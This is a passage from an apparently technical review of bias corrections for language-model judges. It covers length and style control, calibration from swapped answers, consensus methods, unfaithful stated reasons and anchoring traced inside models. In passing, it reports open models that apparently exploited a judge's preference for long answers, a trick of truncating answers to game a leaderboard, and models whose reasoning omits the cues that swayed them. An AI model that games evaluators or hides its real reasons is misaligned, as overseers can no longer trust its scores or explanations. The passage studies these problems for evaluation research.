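The model appears to beat the baseline, with a win rate of 59%, but its corrected win rate is 38%. The corrected rate is an estimate for answers that the model never wrote. If nearly all its answers were longer than the baseline's, the regression would have to extrapolate, and the estimate would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the length effect.

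On the real leaderboard, the correction mostly helped models with short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, and its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The models that fell furthest were open models trained on human feedback. Dubois and colleagues note that this is consistent with such models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" used Chatbot Arena's human votes as an independent check. Across 38 models, correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

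The correction also made the benchmark harder to game. The variation in a model's score across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts fell from about 25% to 10%. But the improvement was uneven, as the win rates below show.

| Model | Concise, uncorrected | Detailed, uncorrected | Concise, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
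| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

In percentage points, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank by three-quarters for GPT-4 Turbo and almost disappeared for Mixtral. It shrank only a little for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and grew for GPT-3.5 and Alpaca. The overall figure looks better than these results suggest, apparently because it measures variation relative to each model's average score, and the correction raised the weaker models' scores.

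### When longer answers are better

Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because a model that tries to be concise can leave out something useful. This is also the main objection to the correction. If an answer wins because it includes an extra step or a necessary caveat, setting the length term to zero removes part of the credit for that content along with the bias. In Soumik's truncated pairs, for example, the longer answer is longer because it is complete.

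Dubois and colleagues don't fully answer this objection. They acknowledge a "simplifying assumption" that the user wants to compare the two models as if their answers were the same length. They also add a penalty that keeps φ small, so that the regression attributes performance to the model term first and only the remainder to length.

The researchers introduced the penalty to prevent a form of cheating in which a developer cuts most answers to a few characters and keeps only the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. Because the model would then lose when its answers are short and win when they are of equal length, the regression would predict a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. The corrected rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

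The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena is better evidence that the correction removes more bias than deserved credit. If it removed mostly deserved credit, agreement with human voters would probably fall. But voters may overrate long answers too, so the correlation can show only that length swayed the judge more than it swayed the voters.

### Style control for human votes

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to the human votes themselves. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, already ranked models with the Bradley–Terry model, and it added terms for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists:

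log-odds that the left answer wins = score of left model − score of right model + style terms

The length difference is relative to the combined length of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, making an answer one standard deviation longer would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers.

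With all the style terms included, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes don't prove that voters had been misled. LMSYS itself notes that step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomized trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

The two methods also differ in how much credit a model keeps when its longer answers are better. Style control uses one length coefficient for all models, so a model whose long answers are unusually good can keep some of that credit in its score. Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates φ separately for each model, so if a model's longer answers win more often because they are better, its φ goes up and the correction removes more of that credit.

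Length control and style control are both still in use. *RainbowPO*, a 2024 study of how to train models on preferences, compared its results using length-controlled win rates, and researchers in 2026 still use length control as a baseline for new corrections. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended style control to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control in the methods for its leaderboard. The maintainers of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still publish style-controlled rankings. One of them updated the data when it was missing a newer model, Gemini Flash 3.5, as shown in *Text style control is out of sync*, an undated exchange with andreferretti.

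### A correction learned from swapped answers

An ordinary swap corrects one pair at a time and needs two calls for each. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, use swaps on a sample of pairs to learn a correction that a developer can then apply to others. It covers the judge's preference for a position and its preference for a label such as "A", and needs no human votes. It works as follows:

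1. The judge compares each sample pair three times. The second time, the answers change places but keep their labels. The third time, each answer takes over the other's label and position.
2. The software records the probability that the judge gives to label "A" each time.
3. It fits a curve that turns each recorded probability into a corrected one. The corrected probability for "A" should be the same in the first two runs, because "A" is the same answer in both. In the first and third runs, the two probabilities should add up to 1, because "A" has become the other answer.

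The curve can never slope downwards, so a higher recorded probability never gives a lower corrected one. Another term stops the fit from returning 0.5 for every pair, which would be perfectly consistent but useless.

Suppose a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.80 when it is answer X and 0.60 when it is answer Y, with "A" in first place both times. These probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.40. A curve that turns 0.80 into 0.62 and 0.60 into 0.38 makes them add up to 1, and the log-odds calculation for a swap gives the same result. If the curve subtracts the same amount of log-odds everywhere, it turns a recorded probability of about 0.71 into 0.5, so "A" would win a new pair only if the judge gave it a probability above about 0.71.

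Li and colleagues also tested a warning that told the judge to ignore the order, length and labels of the answers. They compared it with a correction learned from swaps on the same pairs, but didn't test swap-and-tie. The table shows how well the judges' verdicts agreed across swaps, as Fleiss' kappa averaged over three benchmarks. Like Cohen's kappa, this measure corrects for chance agreement, but here a perfect score is 100. PriDe, an earlier method, divides each probability by the judge's average preference for a label.

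| Judge | No remedy | Warning | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.1 | 25.2 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.6 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 28.7 | 15.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.5 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

The warning lowered agreement for five of the six judges, most for Qwen 14B. CalibraEval raised agreement for all six, but GPT-4o gained only 0.4 points, which may be due to chance. The judges that gained most were still inconsistent afterwards, so choosing a stronger judge would have helped far more than correcting a weak one.

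Greater consistency brought small gains in accuracy. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.1%. In the main experiments, the researchers fitted the curve on the same pairs they used to test it, though without using the correct answers. Fitting the curve on a 10% sample of the pairs gave GPT-3.5 more than 85% of the improvement.

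CalibraEval applies one curve to every pair, so it works best when the bias depends mainly on how confident the judge is. For example, it would miss a bias that is stronger on essays than on code if the judge is equally confident about both. Like an ordinary swap, it can't correct for length.

### From position-free rankings to human preferences

Removing position bias shows more accurately what a judge prefers, but its preferences may still differ from people's. Cai and colleagues address both problems in DIAL, which has three stages. The first is the paired-comparison model described earlier, which estimates a score for each system and an order effect for each judge. The second combines the scores from several judges into a consensus, and the third adjusts this consensus using a limited number of human votes.

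The consensus helps because human votes alone leave a lot to estimate. To rank 20 systems, a developer has to estimate 19 independent scores. If people's preferences follow the judges' consensus, only one number remains, which is how strongly people prefer the better systems. With n human votes and N systems, the expected prediction error above the minimum is roughly:

human votes only: (N − 1) ÷ 2n

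judges' consensus, scaled with human votes: 1 ÷ 2n + Δ

Here Δ is the error that remains because the consensus doesn't fully match human preferences. With 20 systems and 400 votes, the first error is 0.024 and the second is 0.001 + Δ. If Δ is 0.01, the consensus predicts human votes better than the votes alone do until there are about 900 votes, and worse after that. These formulas assume that the consensus is known exactly, so a consensus based on few verdicts would do worse.

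Scaling a consensus can't change the ranking of the systems, however many people vote. Cai and colleagues therefore also propose an adaptive version that lets human votes change the consensus itself. It sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each possible weight would predict a held-out human vote.

The researchers tested DIAL's position correction on five judges that were sensitive to order, with only 5% of the comparisons in the reverse order. In data this unbalanced, a system can gain by appearing first more often. A method that pooled all verdicts and ignored order did much worse than it had with balanced orders, and worse still when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose only by position. DIAL's results stayed stable in both cases. A developer who already balances or randomizes the order has less to gain from the position correction.

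With verdicts from all 21 judges, DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human votes on Chatbot Arena, even when it had few human votes to learn from. A ranking based only on human votes needed at least 800 of them to give a usable result in every test. With just 2,000 verdicts from the judges, the adaptive version improved as human votes increased, but the fixed consensus hardly did.

A competing method, AtC, did nearly as well. It also starts with the position-corrected consensus and adjusts it to human votes. Where both methods could run, AtC and adaptive DIAL differed by at most 0.013 in Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. AtC was measurably better only with 3,200 votes, the largest number tested. The benefit may therefore come mostly from combining judges with human votes, and less from DIAL's way of weighting them.

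DIAL has no length term. If all the judges prefer longer answers, this preference becomes part of the consensus, and human votes can correct it only to the extent that the voters don't share it.

### Calibrating confidence within groups

A judge is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often people agree with it, but it can be well calibrated overall and still biased. Suppose a judge gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better in each of 200 pairs. In 100 of the pairs, the first answer is longer, and people prefer it in 70 of them. In the other 100, the first answer is shorter, and people prefer it in 90. People agree with the judge in 160 of the 200 pairs, or 80%, which matches its confidence. However, the judge is overconfident when the first answer is longer and underconfident when it is shorter.

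*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines bias in this way, as a gap between the judge's confidence and human preferences within a group of pairs. Its method, CaLLM, aims to close the gap in many groups at once:

1. The judge compares each pair once and states its confidence that the first answer is better.
2. A language model turns both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text. The software takes the difference between them and compresses it.
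3. A calibration algorithm, MCGrad, uses pairs with human votes to find groups in which the judge's confidence is too high or too low, and learns how to adjust it.
4. The software applies these adjustments to new pairs.

In the example, CaLLM would lower the judge's confidence to 70% when the first answer is longer and raise it to 90% when it is shorter. It keeps the judge's preference for length only to the extent that human voters share it, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval removes the whole estimated effect of length. CaLLM therefore avoids much of the objection about merit, but it preserves any bias towards long answers in the human votes.

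The basic version has to find the relevant groups in the embeddings. A second version, CaLLM+g, also receives the answers' positions, which answer is longer, and whether either comes from the judge's own model family.

The main experiments used Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge on five human preference datasets. The table shows the median reduction in calibration error with basic CaLLM and with the best of four other corrections: order averaging, CalibraEval, length control, and PORTIA, which interleaves parts of the two answers.

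| Type of group | CaLLM | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 64% | 36% |
| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Model family | 46% | 31% |

The comparison favours CaLLM because it learns from human votes and the error measures the distance from human votes. The other four corrections don't use them, and two of the four, order averaging and CalibraEval, aim to make verdicts consistent after a swap, which this measure doesn't test. A fairer comparison is with ordinary calibration methods that also learn from human votes but apply one correction to all pairs. CaLLM had a lower error than these methods in all 14 combinations of data set and group type.

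Naming the groups, as CaLLM+g does, cut the length error by another 32% on average. On ArenaExpl, a set of 53,800 comparisons by chatbot users, it cut the position error from 3.7% to 2.5%. But the method needs plenty of data. On MT-Bench, with only 709 comparisons, the position error was still 12.5% with the groups named.

CaLLM also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. A correction can improve accuracy only when it moves the judge's confidence across 50%, which changes the winning answer. For example, if the judge is 55% confident in the first answer for a group of comparisons where people prefer the first answer only 40% of the time, the corrected verdict is the second answer.

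### What the corrections need, and why they can't explain a verdict

The main practical differences are in the data each method needs.

| Method | Corrects for | Needs from the judge | Needs from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Length | Preferences on many shared instructions | Nothing |
| Style control | Length and formatting | Nothing, since it adjusts human votes | Many votes |
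| CalibraEval | Position and labels | Token probabilities and three runs per sample pair | Nothing |
| DIAL | Position, then differences from human preferences | Verdicts from several judges, with varied orders | Some votes on the same systems |
| CaLLM | Differences from human preferences within groups | One stated confidence per pair | Votes on many similar pairs |

Token probabilities are the hardest requirement, since not all providers reveal them. The regressions behind AlpacaEval and style control can also work with plain verdicts, and CaLLM needs only a written confidence estimate from the judge. Every method also assumes that new pairs resemble those used to fit the correction. If a developer changes the judge or the type of question, the old correction may be too large or too small.

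These methods estimate average effects, which is enough to correct a ranking. If a judge tends to give one system too much credit for length, the average adjustment can remove much of that advantage even though it is wrong for many individual pairs. Length-controlled AlpacaEval makes the same adjustment for a paragraph of padding as for a paragraph with a needed caveat, if the other terms in the regression are equal. Some of these errors cancel out over 805 instructions, which can't happen in a single comparison.

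CalibraEval and CaLLM can change a single verdict, but they can't show why the judge reached it. In the example with 200 pairs, CaLLM lowers the judge's confidence from 80% to 70% in all 100 pairs where the first answer is longer. The verdict still favors the first answer in every one of those pairs, and CaLLM can't identify the 30 in which people disagreed with it. To find out whether position decided a particular verdict, a developer has to swap the two answers and ask the judge again. To test for length, the developer has to rewrite one answer at a different length with the same content and ask again.

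## Evidence from model internals and stated reasons

The statistical corrections don't require the judge to recognise its own bias, but a warning seems to. A model told to ignore a cue has to recognise the cue's influence, or at least change its answer as if it had. Evidence on whether models can do this comes from the reasons they give for their verdicts and from the internal computations that lead to those verdicts.

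### Labels that change the verdict but not the reason

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and to give a brief reason. The prompt labeled each text with an invented date or type of author. The researchers swapped these labels between the two texts but kept the texts in the same order.

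GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. The true number may be higher, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out in these percentages. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of the 3,400 reasons we counted.

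A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found some exceptions. It tested six judges on the same two tasks and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows some of the results. The shift is the percentage-point difference in how often the judge chose the first text under the two label arrangements. A positive shift means the judge favoured the newer text, the educated author or the Black author.

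| Judge | Label | Task | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Education | Stories | +74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | +71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual answers | +37 | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | Date | Factual answers | +37 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date | Factual answers | +32 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | +30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |
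| Qwen3 235B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

How often a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor indicator of how much the label affects its verdicts. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in nearly half its reasons, but its verdicts showed almost no overall shift. It rarely mentioned education when judging the stories, although that label changed most of its verdicts there. The dates shifted Gemma's and Llama's verdicts equally, although only Gemma mentioned them. Mentioning a cue also doesn't prevent it from affecting a judge's verdicts.

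Across all labels, the average shift was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points), but judges mentioned the labels in only 2% of their reasons for stories, compared with 10% for factual answers. This is possibly because judges give whatever reason sounds appropriate to the task. A recent date is a sensible reason to trust a factual answer, since information goes out of date, but a strange reason to prefer a story.

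These results don't prove that the judges had no access to the labels' influence. The prompt asked why the chosen text was better, which invites comments on its quality. The required format also put the choice before the reason, so the reason could not have affected the choice. A stricter test would be to ask the judge directly whether the label had influenced its choice.

Models that reason before answering can also leave out what really influenced their answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues planted a position bias by always putting the correct answer first in the prompt's worked examples. Models followed the pattern but usually gave other reasons for their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer, models used them but acknowledged this in only a minority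 of their reasoning traces.

Some cues appear in judges' explanations. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but it classed the effect as implicit when judges were told that an answer had been refined. Yin and colleagues' warnings also worked best against citations. Perhaps a warning works better when a judge would give the cue as a reason anyway, because the warning can then rule out that reason. The evidence for this is thin, since the wording of the warning also described the correct answer, and Yin and colleagues' self-critic recognised a fraudulent source but still called the verdict unbiased.

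### Making the judge write its evidence first

If explanations tend to justify a choice after the fact, a developer can require the evidence before the choice. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this on pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences from the source. It compared verdicts and explanations given without labels to those given with correct labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges.

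Their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and cites passages from the source.
2. The software locks the notes, and the judge scores each summary from them alone.
3. The software or judge combines the scores into a ranking.

Tapwal and colleagues report that this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels than their baselines. The fix is procedural because it prevents the judge from revising the evidence to suit its preference. But locking the notes helps less if the judge can see the labels while writing the notes. Hiding the labels at that stage would be safer, and hiding them throughout, if the developer can, would remove the need for the judge to resist them.

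The study also measured how much an explanation changed when false labels left the verdict the same:

explanation shift = (1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations) ÷ 2

The similarity comes from embeddings, so a shift of 0 means the two explanations have the same numerical representation. Measuring the shift could reveal an influence that a count of changed verdicts would miss. However, the researchers randomised the order of the summaries in each trial. If the order differed between the two runs, some of the shift could come from the order instead of the labels.

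A developer can also look for biases without relying on a model's explanations. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated method in which a language model proposes influences, software varies them in the input, and statistical tests check whether decisions change. The method then excludes influences that the models mention in their reasoning. Across seven models and three decision tasks, it found known biases, such as gender and race in hiring, and others that earlier manual analyses had not covered, including writing formality and Spanish fluency. A developer who asked the models what had influenced them would probably have missed these biases and not known to warn about them.

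### Biased reasoning and biased answers

If biased answers always came with visibly biased reasoning, a model could check its reasoning and correct the answer. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this link in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes of social groups. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased.

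Rajwal and colleagues found that the correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 in every case. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. They conclude that models can give biased answers without biased reasoning.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations probably understate the connection. The researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, even though a model can misread a question without relying on a stereotype. The correlation between two yes-or-no measures also can't reach 1 when they occur at different rates. If 10% of the reasoning is biased and 30% of the answers are wrong, the correlation would be only 0.51 even if every biased piece of reasoning led to a wrong answer.

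Their experiment with inserted reasoning is better evidence that reasoning affects the answer. Adding biased reasoning to the prompt made the models' answers less accurate, and adding unbiased reasoning generally improved them. Reasoning from the same model helped more than reasoning from a different one. But step-by-step reasoning that hadn't been selected for being unbiased made some models fairer and others less fair. Asking a model to think carefully therefore isn't enough if its reasoning may be biased.

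These results concern stereotypes, which a reader can often recognise in a sentence. Position bias may not show in a judge's stated reasons, because a judge that favours the first answer can write a sensible comparison of the two answers' content without mentioning their order.

### What models can report about themselves

Models seem to have some knowledge of their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that it used information about itself that the records didn't contain. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

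Newer findings are similarly mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, but that this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested self-reports by inserting the internal representation of a known concept into a model while it ran, then checking whether the model's report reflected it. It found that models can sometimes answer accurately about their internal states, but that apparent introspection is often an illusion.

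Even if a judge accurately reports that it usually favours the first answer, a warning may not work, because the judge may be unable to identify which verdicts the bias decided. Researchers could test this by showing a judge a pair of answers once, asking whether it would pick the same answer with the order swapped, then swapping the answers and checking. If the judge could predict its reversals, a developer could save calls by swapping only the pairs it flagged. If it couldn't, a prompt to correct for position bias would require an adjustment whose size the judge couldn't estimate.

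### How an anchor changes the probabilities

An anchor can change the probabilities a model gives to possible answers without changing its final answer. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured these probabilities in six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. The questions asked what percentage of United Nations members belong to groups such as Asian or French-speaking countries. For each question, he calculated the probability of every whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, then averaged the answers, weighted by their probabilities.

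The average answer was higher after the high anchor in 58 of 60 comparisons, by our count. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift across the models was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's original human experiment. These shifts are 0.13 and 0.36 of the 55-point gap between the anchors. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from one question. The models varied widely. Llama 2's average answer about EU members moved from 31% to 84% after anchors of 30 and 85, while some of Phi-2's answers moved by less than 2 points.

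Valencia-Clavijo then used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. He divided the prompt into four parts: the opening scene, the higher-or-lower question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. He ran the model with all 16 combinations of these parts and averaged how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability of each answer.

The attribution often didn't match the shift in the answers. Each model answered five questions with two pairs of anchors, which gives ten comparisons. GPT-Neo's estimates were higher after the high anchor in all ten, but the high anchor's measured contribution was lower than the low anchor's in eight. This is probably because the attribution score is an equal average over all 101 answers. If an anchor adds 0.7 to the log-probability of every answer, each becomes about twice as likely, but their probabilities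 relative to each other don't change, so the score rises while the estimate stays the same.

Valencia-Clavijo's main significance test has the same problem, because it also averages changes in log-probability over all the answers. Llama 2's 53-point shift was not significant by this test, while a 1.5-point shift in Phi-2 was highly significant. The shifts in the estimates are therefore more informative than the significance labels or the attribution scores. Valencia-Clavijo also says that his method doesn't identify the mechanism inside the models.

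### Tracing an anchor through the model

To find where an anchor acts, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers its components pass to one another. In activation patching, they run the model on the same prompt with and without the anchor. They then copy one component's activations from the run without the anchor into the run with it and see how much the answer changes. If the answer moves back towards the one given without the anchor, that component carries some of the anchor's effect.

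Testing every component this way takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching is a faster approximation:

estimated effect = change in the activation × sensitivity of the output to that activation

For example, if the anchor raises an activation by 2 and each unit of increase lowers the correct answer's score by 0.3, the estimated effect is −0.6. The estimate can be wrong if this sensitivity changes between the two prompts, so a more accurate version averages the sensitivity over several points between them.

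*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* applied these methods to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 100 questions had nine answer options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. The anchored prompt mentioned one of the anchors as a slot-machine result, and the control prompt replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same length.

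Both anchors moved the average answer in the expected direction in all four models. If the anchors were the lowest and highest options, as the description suggests, the gap between the average answers was about 34% of the distance between the anchors for instruction-tuned Qwen and 9% for instruction-tuned Llama. Part of this effect may come from repetition, because the slot machine's number was also one of the options. A model that tends to choose a number it has just seen would score as anchored even if its estimate hadn't changed.

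The researchers ranked the connections between components by how much they contributed to the anchor's effect. They then kept the top 5% at their values from the control prompt and let everything else take its values from the anchored prompt. The table shows how much of the anchor's effect this removed, where 1 means all of it. The effect is the change in the gap between the model's scores for the correct option and the anchor option. "Other version" means that connections found in the base model were used in the instruction-tuned one, or the reverse.

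| Model | Anchor | Connections found with the same anchor | With the opposite anchor | In the other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | Low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, base | High | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | Low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | High | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama, base | Low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama, base | High | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
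| Llama, instruction-tuned | Low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | High | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Intervening on a random 5% of connections removed almost none of the anchoring effect. Low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their top connections, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The model therefore seems to process low and high anchors in much the same way, so one correction might work for both.

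An intervention inside the model can still correct by the wrong amount, so it needs calibration. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, intervening on the connections found with high anchors removed 174% of the effect of low anchors, a large over-correction. Intervening on those found with low anchors removed less than half the effect of high anchors. The article's average of 0.73 for this model hides the over-correction because it counts any value above 1 as 1.

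The connections most important to the effect were in the middle and later layers in Qwen but in earlier layers in Llama, where Huang and colleagues had also found anchoring effects by activation patching. Further training changed which connections mattered most but not their broad location, so a developer would have to repeat the analysis after each update.

The direction of the effect also depended on the number of answer options, even with the same model and question. With two options, the high anchor lowered the instruction-tuned Qwen's average answer by 42% of the range between the options. With nine, it raised the average by 20%. A warning that large numbers push estimates up would therefore be wrong for the two-option version.

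Patching isn't a practical remedy here because it needs activations from a prompt without the anchor, and a developer who has that prompt can use its answer. Patching can show where a cue acts, at least for the prompts and the measure in the experiment, but this doesn't rule out that an instruction could offset the cue. A warning is also part of the input, so it might weaken the signal along these connections or add an opposite one elsewhere. Researchers could test this by tracing the same anchors with and without a warning, but neither this study nor Valencia-Clavijo's included one.

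### Why order matters inside a judge

One possible source of position bias is causal attention, the design in which most language models process each token using only the tokens before it. When a judge compares two answers, it therefore processes the first without any information from the second, but has the first available when it processes the second. The model also encodes each token's position in the prompt, so the same answer produces different activations depending on whether it comes first or second.

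Training can turn this asymmetry into a preference for either position, and judges differ in which one they favour. Valencia-Clavijo cites work by Li and Gao that looked for the internal source of GPT-2's preference for the first option in multiple-choice questions, but such a preference may work differently in a modern judge than in this early model.

Swapping the answers assumes that position has a symmetric effect, and causal attention also gives a reason to doubt this. If the first answer affects how the judge evaluates the second, the effect of position may depend on what the first answer contains. For example, an average answer might look poor after an excellent one, even if the excellent one is judged the same in either order.

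The design also limits the effect of a warning at the end of a prompt. The model has already processed both answers without the warning, so the warning can affect only how the model uses the results when it writes its verdict. A warning at the start can also affect how the model processes the answers. An easy way to test whether this makes the warning more effective is to move the same sentence from the end to the start.

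A more fundamental fix is to change the model so that it treats the two answers symmetrically. It would process each answer with access to the other, or both without it, and the positions it assigns them would not depend on their order in the prompt. As long as any labels such as "A" and "B" stay with the same answers, the judge would then give the same verdict in either order, making a second call with the order swapped unnecessary. PINE, the modification behind Ma and colleagues' order-neutral critic, has the same aim. Such changes require access to the model's internal computation, so developers cannot apply them to judges they can reach only through a provider's interface. Like swapping the answers' order, these changes do not remove verbosity bias.
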